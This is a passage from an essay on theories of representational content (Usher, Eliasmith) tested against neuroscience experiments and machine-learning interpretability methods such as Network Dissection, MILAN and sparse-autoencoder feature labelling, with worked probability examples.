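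Ruth Millikan objects that nobody could count all the counterfactual situations in which a state might occur. Usher replies that the rule requires only the order of the probabilities. He says that in practice neuroscientists use a neutral context, assuming that the circumstances favouring one candidate balance those favouring another.

Natural frequencies and a neutral context can give different referents. Suppose a dog triggers DOG with a probability of 0.95 in daylight and 0.5 at dusk, while a fox triggers it with a probability of 0.6 in daylight and 0.1 at dusk. The dog is the stronger cause in either light. But if 90 per cent of the dogs appear at dusk and 90 per cent of the foxes appear in daylight, the averages are 0.545 for dogs and 0.55 for foxes, so DOG refers to foxes. If each animal appears equally often in daylight and at dusk, the averages are 0.725 for dogs and 0.35 for foxes,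 so DOG refers to dogs. The neutral context gives the more sensible answer here because it compares the two animals under the same mix of lighting.

### The blowfly's motion neuron

To show how neuroscientists measure these dependencies, Usher cites work by the physicist William Bialek and colleagues on H1, the blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. In *Reading a Neural Code*, Bialek, Rieke and colleagues showed a fly a random pattern on an oscilloscope and moved the pattern sideways every half millisecond. The steps approximated white noise, so the pattern's speed at one moment was almost no help in predicting its speed at the next.

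The researchers recorded the times of H1's spikes, t₁, t₂ and so on, and estimated the pattern's velocity as in the cricket experiment, by adding up a fixed curve F for each spike:

v̂(t) = F(t − t₁) + F(t − t₂) + …

They chose the F that minimised the squared error, and then compared the estimate with the true velocity on data they had not used to find F. A fly has an H1 neuron on each side of its head, and the two prefer opposite directions. Since the researchers recorded from only one, they also showed the fly the reversed motion and used the recorded neuron's response in place of the other's.

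With a second of spikes, an observer could estimate the size of a slow back-and-forth movement to within 0.01 degrees, although the fly's photoreceptors are 1.35 degrees apart. For fast movements, the error came close to the minimum that noise in the photoreceptors allows. An estimate made 10 milliseconds after the motion contained almost no information, and waiting longer than about 40 milliseconds brought little improvement. This suits the fly, which can correct its course within 30 milliseconds during a chase. H1 fires at most 100 to 200 times a second, so the fly has to act on a few spikes and can't average over many repetitions as an experimenter would.

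Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, measured how much information H1 transmits without assuming which features of the motion matter. Average mutual information is the difference between two uncertainties:

I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S).

H(R) is the uncertainty about the response before one knows the stimulus, and H(R|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(R|S) comes from the neuron's noise, which one can observe by repeating a stimulus and seeing how much the response varies. H1 transmitted up to 90 bits per second, which is within a factor of two of the limit set by H(R), so at least half of the variation in its spike trains reflected the stimulus.

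These experiments show that H1 carries a great deal of information about motion, but not that it depends on motion more than on anything else. Bialek and colleagues varied the motion of the pattern, so they couldn't test whether H1 depends more on, say, the brightness of the scene or a series of well-timed flashes. Strong and colleagues didn't choose a feature in advance, so their total doesn't identify the feature on which H1 depends most. Supporting Eliasmith's claim that H1 refers to horizontal velocity requires comparisons across a wider range of stimuli.

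The white noise is also unlike what a fly normally sees, which can change how the fly responds. Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues, in *Multiple timescales of adaptation in a neural code*, found that the fly's visual system adapts to the statistics of the stimuli in a way that maximises the information it transmits. The same velocity can therefore produce different responses depending on the surrounding velocities. This complicates both rules because the forward probabilities depend on the mix of stimuli, so researchers can't measure them once in the laboratory and then reweight them to match nature.

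### Searching for the most informative dimension

Experimenters usually show a neuron in the visual cortex a fixed set of shapes, such as crosses, bars, spirals and gratings. This can identify which of these shapes the neuron responds to most strongly, but the neuron might respond even more strongly to a shape outside the set.

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing Neural Responses to Natural Signals*, developed a method that searches for the answer. A dimension of an image is a set of weights, one for each pixel, and the image's value on that dimension is the weighted sum of its pixels. For each dimension, the method compares how often a value x occurs overall with how often it occurs when the neuron spikes:

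I = Σ P(x|spike) log₂ [P(x|spike) / P(x)].

The search adjusts the weights until I, the information per spike, is as high as possible.

This is especially useful with natural scenes, whose features tend to occur together. Suppose that half of all edges are vertical and half are horizontal, and that 75 per cent of vertical edges but only 25 per cent of horizontal ones are in bright areas. A neuron responds only to orientation, and 90 per cent of its spikes occur with vertical edges. Because vertical edges tend to be in bright areas, 70 per cent of its spikes occur with edges in bright areas, although only 50 per cent of all edges are in such areas.

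| Feature | Share of all stimuli | Share of stimuli at a spike | Information per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Bright | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.12 bits |

The neuron seems to respond to brightness only because brightness is related to orientation in the stimuli. Orientation will always score higher in such a case, because brightness is related to the spikes only through orientation. Simpler methods that average the images preceding each spike can mix the two features when the stimuli are natural.

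If one dimension doesn't account for all the information the spikes carry about the images, the method adds another. Sharpee and colleagues used natural scenes and sounds to test the method on simulated visual and auditory neurons, for which they knew the right answer.

This is one of the closest methods in neuroscience to Eliasmith's rule, because it looks for the strongest dependence instead of measuring one the experimenter chose. But it only considers patterns in the input. It could find that a neuron depends on vertical edges in the image, but not that the neuron depends on tree trunks, so it doesn't determine whether the referent is the input or a distant object.

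### Concept cells

Searching is much harder when a neuron responds to something as specific as a person. *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy et al., 2005) reports recordings from patients with epilepsy. To locate the source of their seizures, doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Another responded to Halle Berry, to Berry dressed as Catwoman and to her written name. Neurons like these were later called concept cells.

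The first neuron may respond to many things besides Jennifer Aniston, so we can't conclude that it refers to her. A session with a patient allows time for only about a hundred pictures, and people can recognise many thousands of things. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used the number of responses in these experiments to estimate that a typical neuron in the region responds to about 0.54 per cent of stimuli. If a person recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

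An experimenter would rarely notice this. If a neuron responds to 0.54 per cent of things and the experimenter shows 90 unrelated things, the chance that the neuron responds to none of them is 0.9946⁹⁰, or about 61 per cent. The chance that it responds to exactly one is about 30 per cent, and to more than one about 9 per cent. So more than three quarters of the neurons that respond to any of the 90 would appear to respond to a single thing.

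Under Usher's condition 1, the referent is the strongest of all the causes, including those that nobody tested. If a neuron responds to 100 things and the experimenter has found one of them by chance, the probability that it is the strongest is 1 per cent. In practice the probability may be higher, because the researchers deliberately used people and places that the patients knew, and neurons may respond more readily to familiar things. If they do, the estimate of 50 to 150 is also too high. Even so, a few of the recorded neurons responded to two or more related people, such as Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who both starred in *Friends*. Some concept cells might therefore refer to a group of associated people, and a hundred pictures are too few to find out.

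### Cows and grass

Developers can test an artificial network on millions of images, which largely removes the problem of untested stimuli. They still have to decide how often each kind of image should appear. Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active with probability 0.95 for a cow on grass, 0.2 for a cow on a beach and 0.4 for bare grass. Two researchers test the unit on different collections of photographs.

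| | Farm photographs | Seaside photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cows that are on grass | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Share of grass scenes that contain a cow | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Forward probability for cows | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Forward probability for grass | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Stronger candidate | Cow | Grass |

The figure for cows in the first collection is (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.2), or 0.91, and the same method gives the other figures. The unit's response to each kind of scene is the same in both collections, but according to condition 1 the unit refers to cows in one collection and to grass in the other.

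More generally, if a is the share of cows that are on grass and b is the share of grass scenes with a cow, the two forward probabilities are

P(R|cow) = 0.2 + 0.75a and P(R|grass) = 0.4 + 0.55b.

Cows are the stronger candidate whenever a is greater than about 0.27 + 0.73b. Usher is right that an approximate measurement is enough when one candidate is much stronger, but in this example each candidate can be much stronger, depending on the collection.

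We can't use a neutral context to settle what the unit refers to until we have decided how to divide up the circumstances, because that decision determines what counts as neutral. If we treat grass and beach as the two possible backgrounds, and put half the cows on grass and a cow in half the grass scenes, the figures are 0.58 for cows and 0.68 for grass, so the unit refers to grass. If we instead list meadow, lawn, roadside verge and beach, and give each an equal share, three quarters of the cows are on grass. The figure for cows is then 0.76, and the unit refers to cows.

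Using natural frequencies avoids this problem but brings back another. Artiga and Sebastián object that if content depends on how common things are, one could change what an animal's state represents "by simply killing some bees". This objection also applies to Condition 1, because the forward probability for cows depends on which cows there are, though not on how many. Suppose the seaside has 90 cows on grass, 90 on the beach and ten patches of bare grass. If 85 of the cows on the beach die, the forward probability for cows rises from 0.58 to 0.91, while the probability for grass stays at 0.90. The unit's referent then changes from grass to cows, even though the network hasn't changed.

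The unit might instead refer to cows on grass, which trigger it with a probability of 0.95 in any collection. Eliasmith would exclude this candidate if being on grass is a stimulus condition for cows. But it seems right for this unit, as "long-legged cat" did for the classifier halfway through retraining. It is attractive because its forward probability doesn't vary with the mix, which is a better reason for choosing a referent than a high average over one collection.

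### Neurons that change meaning between datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar effect in the language model BERT. They looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons and directions across many neurons. Within one dataset, the top sentences for a neuron often had something obvious in common, which suggested that the neuron encoded a simple concept. With sentences from another dataset, the same neuron often seemed to encode a different concept.

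They gave two reasons: each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and its sentences tend to occupy their own region of the space of activations. The sentences at the far end of that region in any direction will often resemble one another. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are German-speaking and those in Chile are in a desert, but "north" means neither "German-speaking" nor "desert".

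Some directions did have a consistent meaning across datasets, so BERT's activations may still have stable referents. But a clear pattern in one dataset is weak evidence of a stable referent. Testing several datasets can expose a false pattern, but pooling them requires deciding how much of each to include, as in the cow example.

The choice of data can also affect which vehicles researchers find. *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examines a direction associated with refusing harmful requests in a small chat model. Sparse autoencoders trained on conversations could reconstruct this direction from a few features, while those trained on general text were much worse at it. A researcher who used only general text might never test the vehicle that matters most for refusals.

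### Networks without noise

A neuron may respond to the same picture on only eight of ten showings, but an artificial network normally gives exactly the same activations every time. (A chatbot's answers can vary because the program picks each word partly at random after the network has calculated its activations.) For a single image, the forward probability of a state in a network is therefore 0 or 1. If a unit has a forward probability of 0.8 for dogs, 80 per cent of the dog images in the collection activate it, and all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of images.

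This causes a serious problem for average mutual information. Suppose we test a network on 1,000 equally frequent images in ten classes of 100, and that every image produces a different pattern of activations in a layer. Anyone who knew the pattern could in principle work out which image had produced it, and so also its class. The noise term H(R|S) is zero, and the layer carries

log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits about the class and log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits about the image.

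By Eliasmith's rule, the layer's strongest dependence is on the individual image. The same is true of every other layer that responds to each image with a different pattern, even in an untrained network with random weights. So the measure can't distinguish a layer that has learned to recognise dogs from one that has only scrambled the pixels.

The pointwise measure gives the same figures. A given pattern has an overall probability of 0.001. Knowing its image raises this to 1, a thousandfold increase, or 9.97 bits. Knowing only the class raises it to 0.01, a tenfold increase, or 3.32 bits.

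We could instead treat each candidate as a yes-or-no variable, as in the comparison of "dog" with "dog or fox". The layer then carries 0.47 bits about whether the image belongs to a given class and only 0.01 bits about whether it is a given image, so the measure favours the class. But the layer carries a full bit about whether the image belongs to any given set of 500 images, even if they were picked at random rather than making up five whole classes. With no noise, this version of the measure favours whichever candidate is present half the time.

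### The dispute over information in deep networks

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem for a different reason. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that networks learn in two phases, first fitting their training data and then compressing it by discarding information about the input. They supported this by estimating the mutual information between the input and each layer as training went on.

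*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) argued that the compression depended on the type of unit and on how researchers estimated the information. To get a finite figure that could change during training, researchers had sorted activations into bins and treated all the values in a bin as identical. Suppose a unit's activations are 0.91 and 0.94 for two images of cats, and 0.12 and 0.38 for two images of dogs.

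| Precision | Values for the four images | Information about the image | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimal places | 0.91, 0.94, 0.12, 0.38 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| One decimal place | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Whole numbers | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Nearest ten | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The original experiments used units whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. As training increased the weights, more activations fell into the bins at either end, which lowered the estimated information. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with the more common ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, generally didn't show this compression and still learned well.

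*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explained that the earlier binned estimates had tracked how closely the activations cluster together. In a network without noise whose units never give the same output for different inputs, the true mutual information between the input and a layer can't change during training. It is constant if the inputs come from a finite set, and infinite if they vary continuously. Clustering is useful to measure, since a network that classifies well tends to bring images of the same class together, but it is not the quantity in Eliasmith's rule.

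### Adding noise or limiting the decoder

Goldfeld and colleagues made the network itself noisy by adding a small random number to each unit's output while it runs. The mutual information is then finite and can change with training. Noise can also rank candidates. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1's activation is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and unit 2's is 0.1 for grass and 0 for a beach. Dogs and cats are equally common, as are the two backgrounds, and the animal is independent of the background. Without noise, the layer carries 1 bit about the animal and 1 bit about the background, so the two candidates tie.

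Suppose we now add to each activation a random number drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2. The values of unit 1 for dogs and cats still don't overlap, so the layer carries 1 bit about the animal. The values of unit 2 run from −0.1 to 0.3 for grass and from −0.2 to 0.2 for a beach. These ranges overlap for three quarters of their length, so the layer carries only 0.25 bits about the background, and its strongest dependence is now on the animal.

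But the result depends on where we add the noise. If the next layer multiplies unit 1 by 0.1 and unit 2 by 10, the difference between dogs and cats shrinks to 0.1 and the difference between grass and beach grows to 1. Adding the same noise after this step gives 1 bit of information about the background and 0.25 bits about the animal. A brain has its own noise, which researchers can measure. In most artificial networks, researchers have to choose how much noise to add and where, and this choice can determine the referent.

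Some networks do have noise of their own during training. Dropout, a common technique, randomly alters activations to make a network less dependent on any one unit. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, showed that the mutual information is finite if dropout multiplies activations by random numbers from a continuous range, though switching units on and off at random isn't enough. This noise is less arbitrary than noise a researcher adds to measure the network, but developers normally turn dropout off after training. A theory of reference that relied on this noise would have to explain why it should determine what the finished network represents when it is no longer there.

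Noise also cannot make a layer depend more on a class than on the individual image. The image determines its class, so the layer always carries at least as much information about the image as about the class. In the table of rounded activations, the two amounts become equal. To get "dog" as a referent, a researcher would have to exclude individual images from the candidates or use a different measure.

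One such measure, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), counts only the information that a specified kind of decoder can extract from the activations. Ordinary mutual information counts anything that an ideal observer could work out from them, however complicated the calculation. Suppose two units have the following activations, with all four scenes equally common.

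| Scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0 | 0 |
| Dog on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Cat on a beach | 0 | 1 |
| Cat on grass | 1 | 0 |

An unrestricted decoder can extract 1 bit about the background, which matches unit 1, and 1 bit about the animal, which depends on whether the units agree. A linear decoder can still extract the background, but it gets 0 bits about the animal, because any weighted sum of the two activations that favors the right animal on some images makes mistakes on others that cancel the gain. If the next layer computes the absolute difference between the units, the result is 0 for dogs and 1 for cats, so a linear decoder can now extract the animal but not the background. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, whereas ordinary mutual information about the input cannot, and this increase can help distinguish a trained layer from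 a scrambled one.

If the decoder also has to work on new images, it can't succeed by memorising which pattern belongs to which image, so classes have an advantage over individual images. Eliasmith already uses linear decoders to define content, and might reasonably use them to choose referents too. But in this example, the first layer refers to the background if the decoder is linear, while the background and the animal tie if the decoder is unrestricted. A linear decoder is a fair model of the weighted sum that a single unit in the next layer calculates, but a poor model of what several further layers can do together.

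## Methods that label network units by what activates them

Machine-learning researchers also use statistical dependence to assign meanings to parts of networks, mostly without citing Usher or Eliasmith. They look at which inputs activate a unit and label it, for example, as "dog" or "table lamp". Each label is a proposed referent, so these methods show what happens when people apply a statistical rule to thousands of units at once.

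### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested units in image classifiers against 1,197 visual concepts. They used Broden, a collection of images with labels for colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so one can tell where in an image the lamp is. For each unit, the method has four steps:

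1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of locations across all the images.
2. Mark the regions where the unit is above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the unit is active and the concept is present by the area where at least one of these is true.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

The score in step 3, intersection over union (IoU), combines both conditional probabilities. If R is the unit's being active at a location and S is the concept's being there, then

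1/IoU = 1/P(R|S) + 1/P(S|R) − 1.

A concept needs high values of both to score well, but it can reach the 0.04 threshold with both at only 0.077. The DOG state from the earlier example scores 0.36 for dogs and 0.047 for "neither dog nor fox", although DOG is less likely than usual when neither is present. The method still gives DOG the right label because it keeps only the highest-scoring concept. As in Usher's theory, the comparison matters more than the threshold. But "dog or fox" would score 0.38, so the right label also depends on leaving disjunctions off the list of candidate concepts.

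*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best units on display overlap with their concepts by at most 30 per cent. Step 1 is partly responsible for this. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the locations and a unit is active at 0.5 per cent, the unit can cover at most a tenth of the concept, so its score can't exceed 0.1 even if it is never active anywhere else. (The exact limit varies, because Bau and colleagues calculated each score only on images with labels of the relevant type.)

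Bau and colleagues also showed people the 15 image regions that activated each unit most and asked whether the unit's label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, people accepted 71 per cent of the labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden had too few suitable colours and textures. This tests only the backward probability, because the raters never saw examples of the labelled concept that left the unit inactive.

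The method compares rival causes of each unit's activation, but it doesn't apply anything like Usher's condition 2, so several units can all count as lamp detectors. Bau and colleagues did compare whole sets of vehicles, however. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random combinations of those units, which together carried exactly the same information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. At least in this network, single units were much better vehicles than random combinations.

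### MILAN

A fixed list of concepts can't produce an unexpected label. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes its own. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, highlights the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1 per cent, and looks for the description d that maximises

log p(d|E) − log p(d),

where E is the set of highlighted regions. The first term reflects how likely a person would be to describe those regions as d, and the second how likely a person would be to use d for any unit at all. To estimate them, the researchers collected 60,000 descriptions, three for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, and trained models on the results.

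This is pointwise mutual information, the quantity from which Usher derives both conditions. Usher uses it to relate a unit's activity to things in the world, whereas MILAN uses it to relate a description to images that already activate the unit. MILAN's measure therefore leaves out images that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

In practice MILAN also departs from the formula by giving the second term a weight of 0.2, because at full strength the term penalised common words such as "the" and produced ungrammatical descriptions. The weight can change the label. Suppose people would describe a unit's regions as "animals" with a probability of 0.4 and as "dogs' faces" with a probability of 0.2, and would use these descriptions for 10 per cent and 1 per cent of all units respectively. Under the full formula, "dogs' faces" scores higher, with 0.2/0.01 = 20 against 0.4/0.1 = 4 for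 "animals". With the weight, the scores are 0.2/0.01^0.2 = 0.50 and 0.4/0.1^0.2 = 0.63, so MILAN would label the unit "animals".

MILAN's descriptions matched people's better than Network Dissection's labels did. On BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. But the people, like MILAN, had seen only the most activating regions. One unit in the study is active for grass near animals and inactive for other grass. Someone might label it "grass near animals" from the top images, but they would need pictures of empty fields to know that "grass" is wrong.

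### Labels written by language models

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) extended automatic labelling to text. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in a version of GPT-2, based on text that activated the neuron. A language model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of the 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

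Researchers now label the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way. In a typical set-up, described in *Group-SAE* (2024), a language model receives ten passages that activate a feature and ten random ones, and writes a label. A second model then receives the label and some new passages, and picks out either the passages that activate the feature (detection scoring) or the individual words that do (fuzzing). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that labels scored significantly better when the example passages came from the whole range of activations and not just the top.

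### A label that passes one test and fails the other

Reading the examples that most activate a feature tests the backward probability, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. A sensitivity test measures the forward probability, which is how often the feature fires when the concept is present.

Suppose that a feature fires on 60 of the 10,000 passages in a collection. The table compares four possible labels.

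| Label | Passages it covers | Of these, passages where the feature fires | Backward probability | Forward probability | IoU | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2,000 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.902 |
| Dogs | 500 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.953 |
| Illnesses of dogs | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.950 |
| Epilepsy in dogs | 10 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.583 |

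Someone who read the 60 passages would find dogs in 57 of them and might well label the feature "dogs". That label passes the first test but fails the second, because the feature doesn't fire on 443 of the 500 passages about dogs.

Each measure in the table ranks a different label highest. The backward probability is highest for "animals", because broadening a label can never lower it. The forward probability is highest for "epilepsy in dogs", which is Ryder's problem of narrow classes. IoU is highest for "illnesses of dogs", which seems the best description of what the feature does.

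The detection scores assume an error-free scorer and equal numbers of firing passages and random non-firing ones. "Dogs" scores slightly higher than "illnesses of dogs" because fewer than 5 per cent of the non-firing passages are about dogs, so few of them show that the label is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, which includes passages where the feature does not fire but a similar feature does. If all the non-firing passages in the example were about dogs, "dogs" would score 0.475 and "illnesses of dogs" 0.943.

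Real labels fail in this way too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". New sentences written to fit the label didn't activate the feature, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits the examples because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

### Which scores detect a bad label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked 18 scores that researchers use or might use for labels. In its opening example, the inputs are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires only for the dogs and the cat. The forward probability is 1 for "dog", "cat" and "pet", and the backward probability is 1 for "pet" and "animal". Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. Usher's condition 1, read strictly, would give this unit no referent, because "dog", "cat" and "pet" tie.

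For the main test, they took the correct concept for each unit and made it either too narrow, by removing it from a random half of the inputs that had it, or too broad, by adding it to random inputs until it covered twice as many. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five scores did so reliably: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which averages the forward and backward probabilities in a way that gives more weight to the lower one) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

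The backward probability didn't fall for any unit when the concept became too broad. Correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of units when the test inputs were a random sample, but for only 60 per cent when half of them were strongly activating examples. OpenAI had scored its labels on that kind of mixed sample, and Oikarinen and colleagues use the lower figure to explain why even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had found those errors in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* by testing whether neurons activate on all and only the inputs that their labels describe.

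The scores that passed combine both directions when comparing concepts for one unit. Usher's rule compares causes only in the forward direction, so nothing prevents it from choosing a label that is too narrow. The combined scores have the drawback of depending on how common each concept is, as average mutual information does.

### Features that miss their own cases

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the forward probability without using labels. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked the model to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

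They first examined an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were suitable, raters judged 62 that had failed to activate their features, without being told which passages had failed. The raters found 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate the feature.

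Wider autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. These figures may be too high, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79 per cent of the features in the widest autoencoders.

One reason features miss cases is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found in every autoencoder they tested. Feature 6510 seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it didn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fired instead. When the researchers switched off 1085, the model became much worse at identifying the first letter of "short". But switching it off had no significant effect if they had already removed the part of its direction that stood for "starts with S". So 1085 was supplying information about the first letter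 as well as the word.

This happens because training penalises an autoencoder for having many active features. Using one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short" incurs a larger penalty than building the first into the second. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which one property was present 25 per cent of the time and a second 5 per cent, always with the first. The autoencoder's feature for the first property fired only when the second property was absent. Its backward probability was therefore 1, and its forward probability was 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

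Usher's rule gives an odd result here. Under condition 1, feature 6510 refers to "words that start with S, except 'short'", because that class has a higher forward probability than "words that start with S". Condition 2 doesn't correct this, because every word that activates 1085 starts with S, so 6510 can at best match 1085 as an indicator that a word starts with S. But the model can spell "short", and a simple linear classifier trained on its activations detected first letters better than any of the autoencoders' features. The exception seems to come from the autoencoder, so 6510 is probably the wrong vehicle.

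### Comparing features for one concept

A few studies do compare rival vehicles. In a July 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested some well-known features of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another Claude model rate 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of several concepts. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly didn't fire on passages about those subjects. For example, the brain sciences feature didn't fire anywhere in a passage about scar tissue blocking the growth of nerve fibres, which was rated 10 for neuroscience.

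This is much lower than the average of 0.85 or more that Tian and colleagues found, but the two studies measure the forward probability of different classes. "Passages about neuroscience" is a far broader class than "passages like this feature's top examples", so a feature can be very sensitive to the narrower class and still miss most of the broader one.

Turner and colleagues then counted how many of the most relevant passages activated each autoencoder feature. The well-known features ranked in the top 10 per cent, but they were far from the most sensitive. The feature that fired most often on passages about brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of methods in human-subject studies. Usher's theory predicts this kind of result, because ranking states by their forward probability favours broad ones. The same ranking matched dogs with ANIMAL instead of DOG. Condition 2 would rank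 the features by how often the passages that activate them are about brain sciences.

Turner and colleagues suggest that several features may together represent such a concept, as Eliasmith's theory allows. For example, one feature fired close to the word "brain" in places where the original feature didn't.

Labels can also fail to distinguish between features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five features from one autoencoder whose descriptions all refer to coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words that should activate it according to its description, then tested every feature on every set. If the descriptions captured the differences between the features, each feature should have responded most to its own set. The descriptions were a poor guide to which feature was which.

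### Descriptions based on a feature's effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a feature's meaning also depends on how it affects the model's output. One feature they examine is active mainly in text about business and competition, and it makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. Together, the input text and the effect on output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

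Two new methods describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, which shows which words the feature promotes. The second increases the feature's activation and records which words become more likely. Two tests on thousands of features compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, which are based on the texts that activate the feature most.

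In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher for the first five. This tests the forward direction, but leniently. The DOG state would pass with the label "fox", because DOG occurs with a probability of 0.3 when a fox is present and about 0.09 otherwise, and the test doesn't measure whether dogs raise that probability more than foxes do.

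The output test steers the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge sees the three sets of text and picks the one that fits the description. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge chose correctly 49 per cent of the time with descriptions from top examples and about 56 per cent with those from the first new method. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Descriptions from top examples generally did better on the input test, and combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests.

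The output test does compare rival vehicles, but the rivals are random features, which are much easier to tell apart than five features for coffee. It also measures something different from Usher's rule, which requires a referent to be able to cause the state. Eliasmith's rule does not require this, so the words a feature leads the model to write could at least be candidate referents.

### Models that describe activations in words

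Recent methods train a language model to describe activations directly, so that nobody has to collect examples for each feature. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that these oracles often give vague or invented answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. A correct answer then shows only that the text contained the information. Better training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

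*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other estimates the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the estimate is similar to the original, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation.

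This resembles a test in the forward direction, since it measures how well one can predict the activation from the description. But a false description can still give a perfect reconstruction, as it would if the first model wrote "wolf" for every dog and the second turned "wolf" back into the activation for a dog. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training penalizes descriptions that only the second model can decode.

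The descriptions can reveal information that is hard to get by other means. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B had to identify which of nine languages was the native language of a person who had written an essay in English. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the essay.

A description can still be wrong when the activation changes as it predicts. Suppose a description reads "the model believes it is being tested", and the activation changes as expected when researchers switch between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the activation would change in the same way if it encoded the prompts' artificial style or benchmark formatting. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need ordinary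 requests formatted like a benchmark and tests that look like ordinary requests.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to meeting condition 1, because it ranks several candidate concepts against one another for the same activation. It then ranks the same candidates for a different activation to check that the ranking changes. However, each ranking compares the candidates' directions with a single activation and doesn't measure how often each concept produces a state.

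### What the list of concepts leaves out

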